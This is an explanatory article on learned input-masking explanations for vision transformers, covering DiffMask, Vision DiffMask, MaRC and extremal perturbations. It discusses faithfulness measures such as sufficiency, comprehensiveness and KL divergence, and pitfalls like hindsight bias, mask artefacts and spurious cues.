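# Input masking explanations for vision transformers: how learned masks such as DiffMask find the image patches a model relies on, and where they mislead

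## Vision transformers and explanations by removal

A masking explanation shows which parts of an image a trained classifier depends on for one prediction. The procedure removes parts of the image, runs the classifier on what is left, and looks for the smallest remaining part that keeps the prediction the same. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for text called DiffMask (short for differentiable masking), in which small networks learn to use the classifier's internal activations to predict what to remove. *VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to vision transformers, a family of models that now dominates computer vision, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026).

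### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which takes a network designed for text and feeds it pieces of an image instead of words. The model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, 14 across and 14 down, each 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, called a token, which represents the patch inside the network. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, the token happens to have 768 entries too.

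A list of 196 tokens doesn't show where each patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to every token. At the start of training, these vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from examples that patch 15 is directly below patch 1. The model also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the list. This token doesn't represent a patch, but collects the information needed for classification.

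The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the first step, self-attention lets tokens exchange information. The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all 197 tokens and turns the results into weights a_ij that add up to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. ViT-Base runs this attention operation 12 times in parallel in every layer. In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token that came in, so earlier information can survive. After the last layer, a classification head computes one score per class from the class token alone, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

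After the first layer, the token at the horse's ear already contains some information about the grass and the sky. Some tokens become even less tied to their original patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens with unusually large norms in plain background areas, and showed that the network had repurposed these tokens for internal computation. A strong signal at one location deep in the network therefore may not reflect what the picture shows there. Vision DiffMask uses the internal tokens to choose its mask, but it removes patches at the input, before any mixing has happened.

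### A map can look right and be wrong

An attribution map scores each part of the input by its importance to a prediction. A mask is a map with one number per patch, from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). Either kind of explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping these two qualities separate.

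In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that both did well on a standard photo collection: a neural network and an older type of classifier built on Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of image features. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in a corner. For the older classifier, the attribution map was brightest on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures lowered its "horse" score considerably, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output.

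Suppose someone explains both classifiers with the same neat outline of the horse. The outline looks equally sensible for each, but it is roughly faithful to the neural network and false for the other classifier.

Vision transformers can rely on patches outside the object they are classifying. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) deleted one token at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. In some photographs the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. They also compared three models with the same architecture but different training, using 26,317 images that all three classified correctly. For each image they divided the influence of the strongest token outside the object's bounding box by that of the strongest token inside it. The average ratio was 0.64 for the model trained on labelled images,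 and 0.35 and 0.68 for two models pre-trained without labels. A bounding box is a crude guide to which patches should count, since a rugby player is reasonable evidence for a rugby ball, but the differences between the models show that the image and the correct answer are not enough to determine which patches a given model used.

Even how well a map locates the object is easy to overstate. Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based map, on a vision transformer. The map's brightest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box in 93% of images, compared with 61% for a random pixel. Only 56% of the map's total score lay within the object's exact outline.

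Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies. They call for grading faithfulness on a scale instead of as pass or fail.

### Patches that suffice and patches that are needed

"Which patches matter?" runs two questions together. One asks which patches are enough to produce the prediction on their own. The other asks which patches the prediction cannot do without. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, gave each question a measure. Write m(x) for the probability of the predicted class on the full input x, r for the part that the explanation marks as important, and x∖r for everything else:

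sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the marked part alone nearly reproduces the original probability. For comprehensiveness, a high score is good, because removing the marked part should lower the probability.

In the earlier example of the horse with the source tag, suppose the classifier can use either cue. To illustrate with invented numbers, it gives "horse" a probability of 0.90 on the full photograph and 0.88 with the tag alone, so the tag has an excellent sufficiency score of 0.02. With everything except the tag, the probability is 0.87, so the tag has a poor comprehensiveness score of 0.03. The tag is enough but isn't needed, because the horse without the tag is also enough. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set will return the tag because it covers fewer patches, and a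 reader who takes the result as a list of everything the classifier used will be misled.

Both measures follow a single class, which can hide high scores for other classes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests a vision transformer on a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the best dog class scored 8.14 before the softmax and the best cat class 7.59. An explanation of "dog" alone leaves out that a cat class scored almost as high.

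Nalmpantis and colleagues therefore compare the whole list of class probabilities before and after masking. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With y for the original prediction, ŷ for the masked one, and k running over the classes, it is

D_KL[y ‖ ŷ] = Σ_k y_k · ln(y_k / ŷ_k)

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In a small example, again with invented numbers, mask A keeps most of both animals and mask B removes the cat.

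| | Original | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency score for "dog" | | 0.08 | −0.27 |
| KL divergence from the original | | 0.016 | 0.475 |

For mask A the sum is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.42) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.38) + 0.20 × ln(1), or 0.087 − 0.071 + 0, which gives 0.016. For mask B it is −0.216 + 0.691 + 0, or 0.475. The 0.691 comes from "cat", whose probability fell to a tenth of its original value. Mask B does better on the sufficiency score, since "dog" is now more probable than before. Mask A does better on KL divergence, since the model's overall prediction has barely changed. At the tolerance of 0.1 that Nalmpantis and colleagues set at the start of training, only mask A would pass. Consistent with this, Vision DiffMask tends to highlight all the prominent objects in photographs that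 contain several.

The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping them for mask B gives 0.26 instead of 0.475. With the original distribution first, the measure heavily penalizes a mask that reduces a class's probability to nearly zero when the model had given that class substantial probability.

### Why attention weights and gradients are not enough

A transformer computes attention weights anyway, but they don't reliably show which patches matter. Attention rollout, a popular method based on them, multiplies the weights together layer by layer to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token. But a weight is only one factor in what a token passes on. A small weight on a large value vector can still contribute a lot, and the feed-forward steps then transform the result. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) also argue in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*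 that attention is only one component in a chain of nonlinear operations. High weights can also mislead, because the oversized background tokens attract far more attention than their content warrants. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) discusses this effect under the name "attention sinks".

The benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues shows that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On movie reviews, attention weights agreed more closely with the passages people had marked than did LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1). But removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. Those results are for text models, and the dispute over attention remains open. In medical imaging, Chung, Won and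 colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, found that attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers.

Gradients have a different weakness. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, and that response can be zero even for an input that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant, yet setting x back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. An image patch can get a low score in the same way if it has already raised the model's output to a level where small changes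 to the patch have no effect.

Both DiffMask papers are motivated by the limits of attention and gradient methods. De Cao and colleagues argue that these methods cannot guarantee that the network ignores features with low scores. Nalmpantis and colleagues add that nothing guarantees the output will stay the same once those features are removed. Masking tests this directly by removing the patches and running the model again.

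### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, showed that 26 published methods differ in only three respects: how they remove part of the input, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effect. Occlusion, for instance, sets one region at a time to zero, measures the predicted probability, and scores the region by the drop. Methods based on Shapley values average a patch's effect over many combinations of the other patches. Vision DiffMask replaces each removed patch with a learned vector, measures the full set of class probabilities, and summarises the effect as a small set of patches that preserves them.

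The choices are largely independent of one another. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a longer version of the work, recombines them into more than 60 new methods. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore disagree without either being wrong. One may show which parts of the image are sufficient for the prediction and the other which are necessary, or they may define "removed" differently. How to define removal is the awkward choice, because a standard classifier needs a complete image as input. Most methods only simulate an absence, and the altered image may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

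A mask supports only a narrow claim. For the horse photograph, the claim might be that with this vision transformer, and with this replacement vector in 170 of the 196 patches, the remaining 26 yield class probabilities within a KL divergence of 0.1 of the original. Anyone who has the model can check that with a single run. The claim does not carry over to another horse picture, or to a second model with the same architecture but different training. It also does not establish which features of the 26 patches the model used, such as the shape of the head or the colour of the coat, or whether another set of 26 would have worked as well. The model may also have used the other 170 patches when it had the whole photograph.

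## Fitting a mask to a single image by gradient descent

Vision DiffMask trains small networks that can then predict a mask for any image. An older and simpler approach fits a new mask to each image. A program adjusts the mask until the classifier gives the desired output on the masked image, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The program cannot try every mask, since even 196 patches allow 2^196 combinations of kept and removed patches. Mask values can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the program can calculate how a slight change in each value would affect the output. It then uses gradient descent to move all the values a little in the direction that improves the result, runs the classifier again, and repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times.

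### Preserving the evidence or deleting it

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out two versions of the search. Write z_i for the mask value of pixel i, x̃ for the masked image, and f_c(x̃) for the probability that the classifier gives to class c:

preservation: minimise α · Σ_i z_i − f_c(x̃)

deletion: minimise α · Σ_i (1 − z_i) + f_c(x̃)

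The mask is optimized to find either the smallest region that is enough on its own to keep the probability high (the preservation game) or the smallest region whose removal makes the probability fall sharply (the deletion game). The weight α sets how much the region's area counts relative to the probability.

Preservation looks for a small region that is enough to maintain the model's prediction, so its mask can leave out other evidence for the same class. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) ran a recent preservation method, SEAMS, on photographs with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries. The masks kept only one or a few of the objects. According to *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), deletion usually gives a smaller region than preservation because destroying the evidence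 for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. But when the evidence is redundant, deletion gives the larger region. For the horse photograph with the source tag, preservation can return the tag alone, while deletion has to remove both the tag and the horse.

Fong and Vedaldi mostly played the deletion game on a convolutional network (the dominant kind of image classifier before the vision transformer), and they blurred what they removed. In a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon, even though the picture also showed a jar full of sauce. They checked this by blurring each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability more than blurring the jar. They tentatively suggest that pictures of chocolate sauce in the training data contain more spoons than jars.

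### Masks that draw on the picture

Without further restrictions, gradient descent often finds masks that lower the loss for the wrong reason, by creating lines and textures that are not in the photograph. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 mask values to adjust, so the optimiser can produce them by darkening some pixels and sparing their neighbours. The classifier learned from ordinary photographs, and its output on such unnatural pictures can be almost anything.

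Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that put sharp patterns in the sky and left alone the pole it should have deleted. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) found the same fault in the preservation game, where an unrestricted mask for a photograph of a barn drew the outlines of a second, imaginary barn. They measured the fault by counting the edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, and dividing by the number of edges in the original. Over 500 images, unrestricted masks scored extremely high and smooth masks scored close to zero. Yet the unrestricted masks did best on another of their measures, the class probability retained for the amount of image information kept, so checking that the prediction survives does not rule out invented shapes.

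Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 remedies all limit the fine detail in the mask. They learned a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, then enlarged and blurred it to cover the image. They added a penalty on differences between neighbouring values, known as total variation. They also shifted the mask at random by a few pixels at each step, so that a pattern that works only in one exact position would not help. To test the results, they simplified the finished masks into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The class probability fell quickly, even when they filled the removed region with a flat colour or noise instead of the blur used during fitting. This is fair evidence that the masks had located regions of the image and did not depend on one delicate pattern. With these restrictions, though, the method did poorly on very small objects.

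### Fixing the area in advance

When penalties for area and roughness are added to the class score, the resulting mask depends on weights that have no natural values, and masks made with different weights are hard to compare. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by fixing the area. Their program searches for the smooth mask that gives the highest class score while keeping exactly a set fraction of the image. It repeats the search for several areas, from 5% to 80%, and reports the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, usually the score of the full image. They call the result an extremal perturbation.

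To hold the area fixed, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For example, a mask of four pixels might have values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, with a target area of one half. The sorted values 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 are compared with 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the sum of squared differences is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. A heavy weight on this sum forces the mask towards the right size and also towards values of 0 and 1. To make the mask smooth, the program gives each pixel the largest value that any nearby point contributes, with contributions fading over distance. A point set to 1 stays at 1 and the mask falls off gradually around it, whereas ordinary blurring would pull an isolated 1 down towards its neighbours.

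In principle, no mask smaller than an extremal mask reaches the same score. This may not hold in practice, because gradient descent can miss the best mask and the program tries only a handful of areas. Still, in 98.45% of the test images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the reported size. But showing more of an image can also lower the score. For a picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole.

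### MaRC, term by term

Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, play both games at once. Their method, MaRC (for mask-based rationale creation), works on text as well as images. It blends the original x with an uninformative replacement b to make two inputs, the masked image and its complement:

x̃ = z · x + (1 − z) · b

x̃ᶜ = (1 − z) · x + z · b

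Wherever the first shows the photograph, the second shows the replacement. With L for the logarithm of the probability of class c, the program minimises

−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + α_z · (mean of z)² − α_σ · (mean of ln σ)

The first term rewards a high probability on the kept part, and the second rewards a low probability on everything else. The third, the sparsity penalty, squares the mask's mean, so it falls more when a large mask shrinks than when a small one shrinks by the same amount. At the weight of 0.25 that Brinner and Zarrieß used for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, shrinking a mask from 60% of the image to 50% lowers the penalty by 0.0275, while shrinking it from 20% to 10% lowers it by 0.0075.

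The horse photograph shows what the complement adds. This example uses the earlier invented probabilities and a probability of 0.02 for the background alone. It assumes that the tag covers 2% of the image and that the tag and horse together cover 32%.

| | Keep the tag | Keep tag and horse |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "horse" from the kept part | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "horse" from the complement | 0.87 | 0.02 |
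| First term | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Second term | −0.139 | −3.912 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.0001 | 0.026 |
| Sum | −0.011 | −3.781 |

The masks score almost the same on the first term, but the larger mask does better on the second, because removing only the tag leaves a recognisable horse. Concluding from a mask of the tag alone that the classifier ignored the horse would be hindsight bias, which DiffMask is meant to avoid.

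The last term, with σ, concerns smoothness. MaRC learns two numbers for every pixel i, a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and calculates the mask from them:

z_j = sigmoid( Σ_i w_i · exp(−d(i, j)² / σ_i) )

Here d(i, j) is the distance between pixels i and j, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each weight also affects nearby pixels, and its effect falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. A pixel two steps away receives 37% of the weight when σ_i = 4 and 2% when σ_i = 1. The ln σ term rewards wide curves, which make neighbouring mask values more similar, but with diminishing returns, so raising σ from 1 to 2 adds as much reward as raising it from 10 to 20. The mask can still have narrow curves and sharp boundaries where the class scores favour them, whereas a coarse, blurred grid rules them out. For images, Brinner and Zarrieß add a penalty on the squared difference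 between adjacent mask values.

If the replacement b is a single colour, such as white, then removing a white wall changes nothing, and the mask values there mean nothing. For a convolutional network, ResNet-101, MaRC therefore averages the two score terms over a black, a white and a mean-coloured replacement. (The printed formula for this average reverses the signs of the two scores, which would reward masks that destroy the prediction.) ViT-B/16 often seemed to treat plain colours as evidence for particular classes, so for that model Brinner and Zarrieß used only a blurred copy of the photograph. In a test by Trędowicz and colleagues, a mask fitted with a blurred surround kept the probability of "spaniel" at 0.93, but changing the surround to grey lowered it to 0.34.

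### The choice of score decides what the mask covers

Brinner and Zarrieß used two scores to explain the same ViT-B/16 prediction for the same picture of an animal. The mask covered only the head and tail when the score was the softmax probability. When the score was a mixture of nine parts sigmoid to one part softmax, the mask covered all the parts that indicated the class, except those that pointed strongly to other classes.

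The two functions differ because a softmax probability depends on the scores of rival classes, while a sigmoid depends only on the class's own raw score. Suppose that the head and tail give the correct species a raw score of 3 and a similar species 0, and that adding the body raises these to 5 and 4. With only these two classes, the softmax probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73, because the body raises the rival's score more. The sigmoid rises from 0.95 to 0.99. Optimising with softmax therefore favours removing the body and keeping the patches that separate this species from others, while optimising with the sigmoid favours keeping any patch that counts towards the species, including the body.

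That comparison rests on one picture, but Trędowicz and colleagues give a second. A small vision transformer assigned a photograph of a sundae probabilities of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". A mask fitted to preserve the "ice cream" probability kept the white scoop, and one fitted to "chocolate sauce" kept the brown drizzle. Each kept about 1.5% of the image. A mask fitted to preserve the whole final class token, from which the model computes all its class scores, kept both regions and 10.5% of the image in total. Over ten images, masks kept an average of 1.7% for a single class probability and 8.6% for the class token. A small mask may therefore mean only that the loss required very little of the model's output to stay the same.

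Masks also vary by chance from run to run. Repeated runs on the same image, model and target produced masks with an average overlap of 0.62 (shared area divided by combined area). Masks for the vision transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by only 0.13, so chance doesn't explain most of the difference between the two models' masks.

### What a smooth mask can hide

Smoothness keeps the optimiser from drawing objects that aren't in the image, but it also assumes that evidence comes in connected regions. Brinner and Zarrieß tested its effect on film reviews, where smoothing ties neighbouring words together. When they removed the reward for wide curves, which encourages smoothing, agreement with passages that people had marked fell from 0.163 to 0.091. Comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535, and sufficiency became slightly worse, from 0.028 to 0.036. Smoothing thus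 made the explanations much more plausible but barely changed their faithfulness. This is expected, since Brinner and Zarrieß had also chosen the settings for these experiments by how coherent the explanations looked.

Some classifiers do respond to scattered evidence. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They removed pixels step by step, without requiring the mask to be smooth, and kept those the network needed to stay at least 99% confident. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels remained, in scattered patterns that look meaningless to people.

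To test whether these scattered pixels were artefacts too, Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers on images reduced to 5% of their pixels. The new classifiers did well on unseen images reduced in the same way, and better than with random pixels. The first network chose the pixels, so their positions could reveal the class, but the result still makes it hard to dismiss them as mere noise. The pixel sets were also specific to the network that produced them. One network classified its own sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them.

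If a network relied on scattered pixels, a smooth mask would still select a compact region, probably the object, and the prediction would hold because the region contains enough of those pixels. The mask wouldn't show that the network ignored the rest of the region. Masks over whole patches have the same limit, because if the network used 5% of the pixels, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, each 16 by 16 patch would contain about 13 of them and no patch would stand out.

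Kolek and colleagues designed ShearletX to capture fine detail without the artefacts. It splits the image mathematically into edges and textures at different scales, then masks those components. Turning them down creates few new edges, so the mask needs no smoothness penalty. In a picture of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child, which a smooth mask over pixels could not do. But it took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues.

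### The cost of starting afresh

MaRC needs hundreds of forward and backward passes through the classifier and takes about a minute per image on ViT-B/16. In their main comparison, Trędowicz and colleagues allowed SEAMS and extremal perturbations 6,000 passes each, which took 49 and 40 seconds respectively. Two gradient-based methods took about one second each. Shorter searches can be good enough. With 600 passes, SEAMS took 4.9 seconds and did better than with 6,000 on a test that keeps only the top 10% of pixels, because the longer search made the masks so sparse that they ranked fewer pixels. Since the search starts from scratch for each image, MaRC would take almost 35 days on one machine to process the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard photo collection for testing classifiers.

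## How DiffMask predicts a mask from the model's own activations

Most of Vision DiffMask's computation happens once, during training. Nalmpantis and colleagues trained it for 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 18 hours on ImageNet, using one consumer graphics card. At a minute per image, MaRC could explain about 1,700 photographs in those 28 hours. After training, Vision DiffMask produces the mask for a new image with a single run of the classifier and its own small networks. Such explanations are called amortised because they come from a network trained on many examples instead of a new search for each one.

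De Cao and colleagues gave up the search partly for speed. They also argue that searching one example at a time gives a misleading picture of the model, even when the search succeeds.

### One digit that is enough

The DiffMask paper demonstrates the method on a task simple enough for its authors to work out how the network solves it. The network receives a sequence of digits and a query of two digits, and outputs whether the first query digit occurs more often than the second. For example, if the query is 8 and 1 and the sequence is 8 3 1 8 5, the answer is yes, because the sequence contains two 8s and one 1.

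An exact search tries every subset of the sequence and returns the smallest one that preserves the answer. Here it returns a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also makes the answer yes. De Cao and colleagues found that the search always returned a single digit. But the network had to count both 8s and 1s to determine that there were more 8s. The search misses this because it only looks for a subset that gives the same answer, not for the digits the network used to reach it. Hindsight bias is the mistake of inferring that a model ignored an input because removing that input leaves the answer unchanged.

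The same thing happened with a model that answers questions about a passage of text. Exact search kept the words of the answer and discarded everything else, including the question. The model will return the answer when that is its only input, but it needs the question to find the answer in the full passage.

To score explanations on the digit task, De Cao and colleagues needed to know the correct one, so they built a network whose layers do separate jobs. A feed-forward layer combines each digit with the query, one digit at a time, so it cannot count. A recurrent layer then processes the results in order, and a linear classifier gives the answer from the recurrent layer's final state. The network was right more than 99% of the time. The feed-forward layer produced only two numbers per digit, and plotting them showed that a straight line separated the digits in the query from all the others.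 The feed-forward layer therefore filters the digits, and the recurrent layer counts them. A correct explanation of the filter's output gives equal weight to every 8 and every 1, and no weight to anything else.

The KL divergence is infinite when an explanation gives zero weight to a digit that deserves some, so it can't be used to score exact search. De Cao and colleagues therefore also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each of two distributions with their average. An explanation scores 0.22 if it puts all its weight on one of two relevant digits, and 0.32 if it puts all its weight on one of three. Exact search and integrated gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, both averaged 0.27 over the test set. Two perturbation methods that optimise each example separately averaged 0.18 and 0.24, and DiffMask averaged 0.00.

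That result is nearly perfect, but it comes from a very small network and from a version of DiffMask that masks the output of the feed-forward layer, whereas Vision DiffMask masks only the input. For masks on the digits themselves, De Cao and colleagues show plots instead of a score, and report that the pattern in those plots held across the test set.

### From activations to votes

DiffMask begins with an ordinary run of the model on the complete input, and stores the output y and the activations at every layer. It has a gate for the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and one for each layer after that. A gate is a small neural network with one hidden layer. For each token i, the gate at layer ℓ takes the token's activations up to that layer and produces a vote v_i, which is 1 to keep the token and 0 to remove it. DiffMask then multiplies the votes:

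z_i = v_i⁽⁰⁾ · v_i⁽¹⁾ · … · v_i⁽ℓ⁾

DiffMask removes a token if any layer's gate is zero, on the reasoning that evidence from one layer is enough to call the token unnecessary. It then blends the input with a replacement vector b using the same formula as MaRC, but it learns b together with the gates.

The model then runs a second time, on the masked input x̂, and produces a new output ŷ. Training compares ŷ with y. If they are too far apart, it adjusts the gates to keep more tokens, and if they are close, to remove more. The model's own weights never change, and nobody labels any token as important. (In training the votes are random draws that can also fall between 0 and 1, and afterwards each gate gives a probability of keeping the token.)

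For the sequence 8 3 1 8 5, the gate on the embeddings receives each digit without the query. Its input doesn't show which digits matter, so it outputs 1 for all five. The gate on the feed-forward layer receives activations that separate the query digits, 8 and 1, from the rest, and outputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The product of the two sets of outputs equals the second set, so the recurrent layer still has two 8s and one 1 to count. The plots of De Cao and colleagues show this pattern, with equal weight on all digits at the embeddings and equal weight on the query digits one layer later.

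The version for hidden states replaces some of the activations at one layer with a vector learned for that layer, then runs only the remaining layers. It does not multiply votes, because it is meant to test whether the activations at a layer predict their own usefulness.

### What a gate cannot know

Exact search keeps one digit of that sequence and DiffMask keeps three, although both are designed to keep as few as possible. They differ because a DiffMask gate receives only one digit's activations at a time and must apply the same rule to every token of every example. A rule that keeps the 8s and removes the 1s works on 8 3 1 8 5, but on 8 1 1 it leaves a lone 8, which changes the answer from no to yes. The gate also cannot keep just one of the 8s, because it has no information about whether the sequence contains another. Across the whole dataset, it can safely remove only the digits outside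 the query.

De Cao and colleagues say that a mask reveals what a layer "knows" can be dropped. They mean that if a gate can predict from a layer's activations, over thousands of examples, which tokens are dispensable, then those activations contain that information. A search on one example doesn't need the activations to contain it, because the search can remove tokens and check the result.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) reports a close parallel for networks that process graphs. Its method, GraphMask, uses gates to remove edges, the connections between the points of a graph. In a toy problem where the correct explanation consisted of all the black and blue edges, exact search, the established method GNNExplainer, and GraphMask fitted to one example at a time each kept only a single black edge. GraphMask with gates trained over the dataset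 kept exactly the black and blue edges. Both versions of GraphMask had the same objective, so this is good evidence that training over the dataset made the difference.

De Cao and colleagues also tried switching off amortisation in the version that masks hidden states. This failed differently, with the method masking every hidden state. When training covers one example, b has to reproduce only one output, which a vector with hundreds of entries can easily encode. The model then reaches its original prediction from copies of b alone, and the explanation implies that no hidden state mattered. With amortisation, the whole dataset shares b, so it cannot hold a different answer for every example.

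The collapse is a risk of learned replacement vectors more than of search in general. Methods that fit a mask to a single image usually fill the removed area with a blur or a fixed colour, which the optimiser cannot change. They can still return one sufficient digit or one source tag, but they cannot encode the answer in b.

Sharing the gates also makes the attributions vary less by chance. Over five training runs with different random starts, the attributions DiffMask gave to the input words of a sentiment classifier had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

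### Following a decision through the layers

If the product stops at layer ℓ, the mask depends only on what the model has computed by then. De Cao and colleagues used such masks to study a 24-layer version of BERT, a text transformer, that answers questions about a passage. One question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage names Stanford University, where they practised, and the Santa Clara Marriott, where they stayed. The gates did not remove the hotel until layers 13 to 16. De Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT needs that many layers to determine that the hotel is irrelevant.

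Averages over the validation set look sensible too. The gates removed conjunctions at the embeddings and prepositions at the first layer, but usually kept proper nouns until after layer 14. When BERT gave a wrong answer, the masks still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time, which may mean that this answer was still a candidate.

When a gate removes an "and" at the embeddings, BERT cannot have recognised that the word is irrelevant, because it has not processed anything yet. The gate has learned from the training data that BERT generally doesn't need conjunctions. This is a true and useful fact about BERT's behaviour, but the gate stores it. Nalmpantis and colleagues call the gates "probing models" on their conference poster. A probe is a small network trained to extract information from a model's activations. All probes share this limitation, because a probe's success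 shows that the information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Masks on hidden states can also differ sharply from masks on the input. In a sentiment classifier, the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text could be removed from the input, yet their hidden states mattered more than those of any other kind of token. BERT gathers information from the sentence at those positions, regardless of their input vectors. Vision transformers similarly reuse some background tokens for internal computation. An input mask can therefore correctly mark a patch of sky as removable even though the network relies on the token at that position for something else. In the released code of Vision DiffMask, the gates for hidden states appear only in disabled lines.

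### Fourteen gates for twelve layers

Nalmpantis and colleagues use 14 gates for a vision transformer with 12 layers. Each gate receives two vectors for a patch and joins them end to end. One is always the patch's embedding before the model adds the position vector, and the other depends on the gate.

| Gate | Second vector | Information available about the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same embedding again | Its own pixels |
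| 2 | The embedding with the position vector added | Its pixels and location |
| 3 to 14 | The patch's token after layers 1 to 12 | Its pixels, its location and whatever it has taken in from other patches |

In ViT-Base both vectors have 768 entries, so a gate takes 1,536 numbers as input. It handles each patch separately, so information about neighbouring patches can reach it only through the patch's token, after self-attention has brought that information in. This includes, for example, whether a brown patch lies next to a horse's head or in a ploughed field. The arrangement is simpler than the one De Cao and colleagues describe for text, where a gate can take input from every layer up to its own.

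The output of the gate for layer ℓ is

u⁽ℓ⁾ = α · MLP([h̄⁽⁰⁾; h⁽ℓ⁾]) + β

Here h̄⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding without position, h⁽ℓ⁾ is the second vector, and MLP is a two-layer feed-forward network. A large positive u makes a vote to keep the patch nearly certain, and a large negative u does the same for a vote to remove it. In the released code, the MLP ends in a function that limits its output to between −1 and 1, so with the CIFAR-10 settings of α = 15 and β = 8, u ranges from −7 to 23.

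The final mask is the product of all 14 gates, so small reductions in each gate compound. If every gate gives a patch a 95% chance of staying, the product is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. A patch's mask value ends up near 1 only if all 14 gates are very close to 1, while a single gate near 0 is enough to remove the patch. In practice, Nalmpantis and colleagues find that the finished masks have hard boundaries, with few patches at intermediate values.

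For a 224 by 224 image, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between grid points in proportion to distance, enlarges the grid to one value per pixel. If a kept patch with value 1 borders a removed patch with value 0, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.5. These gradations make the map look more detailed than it is, because the gates produce only one value per patch.

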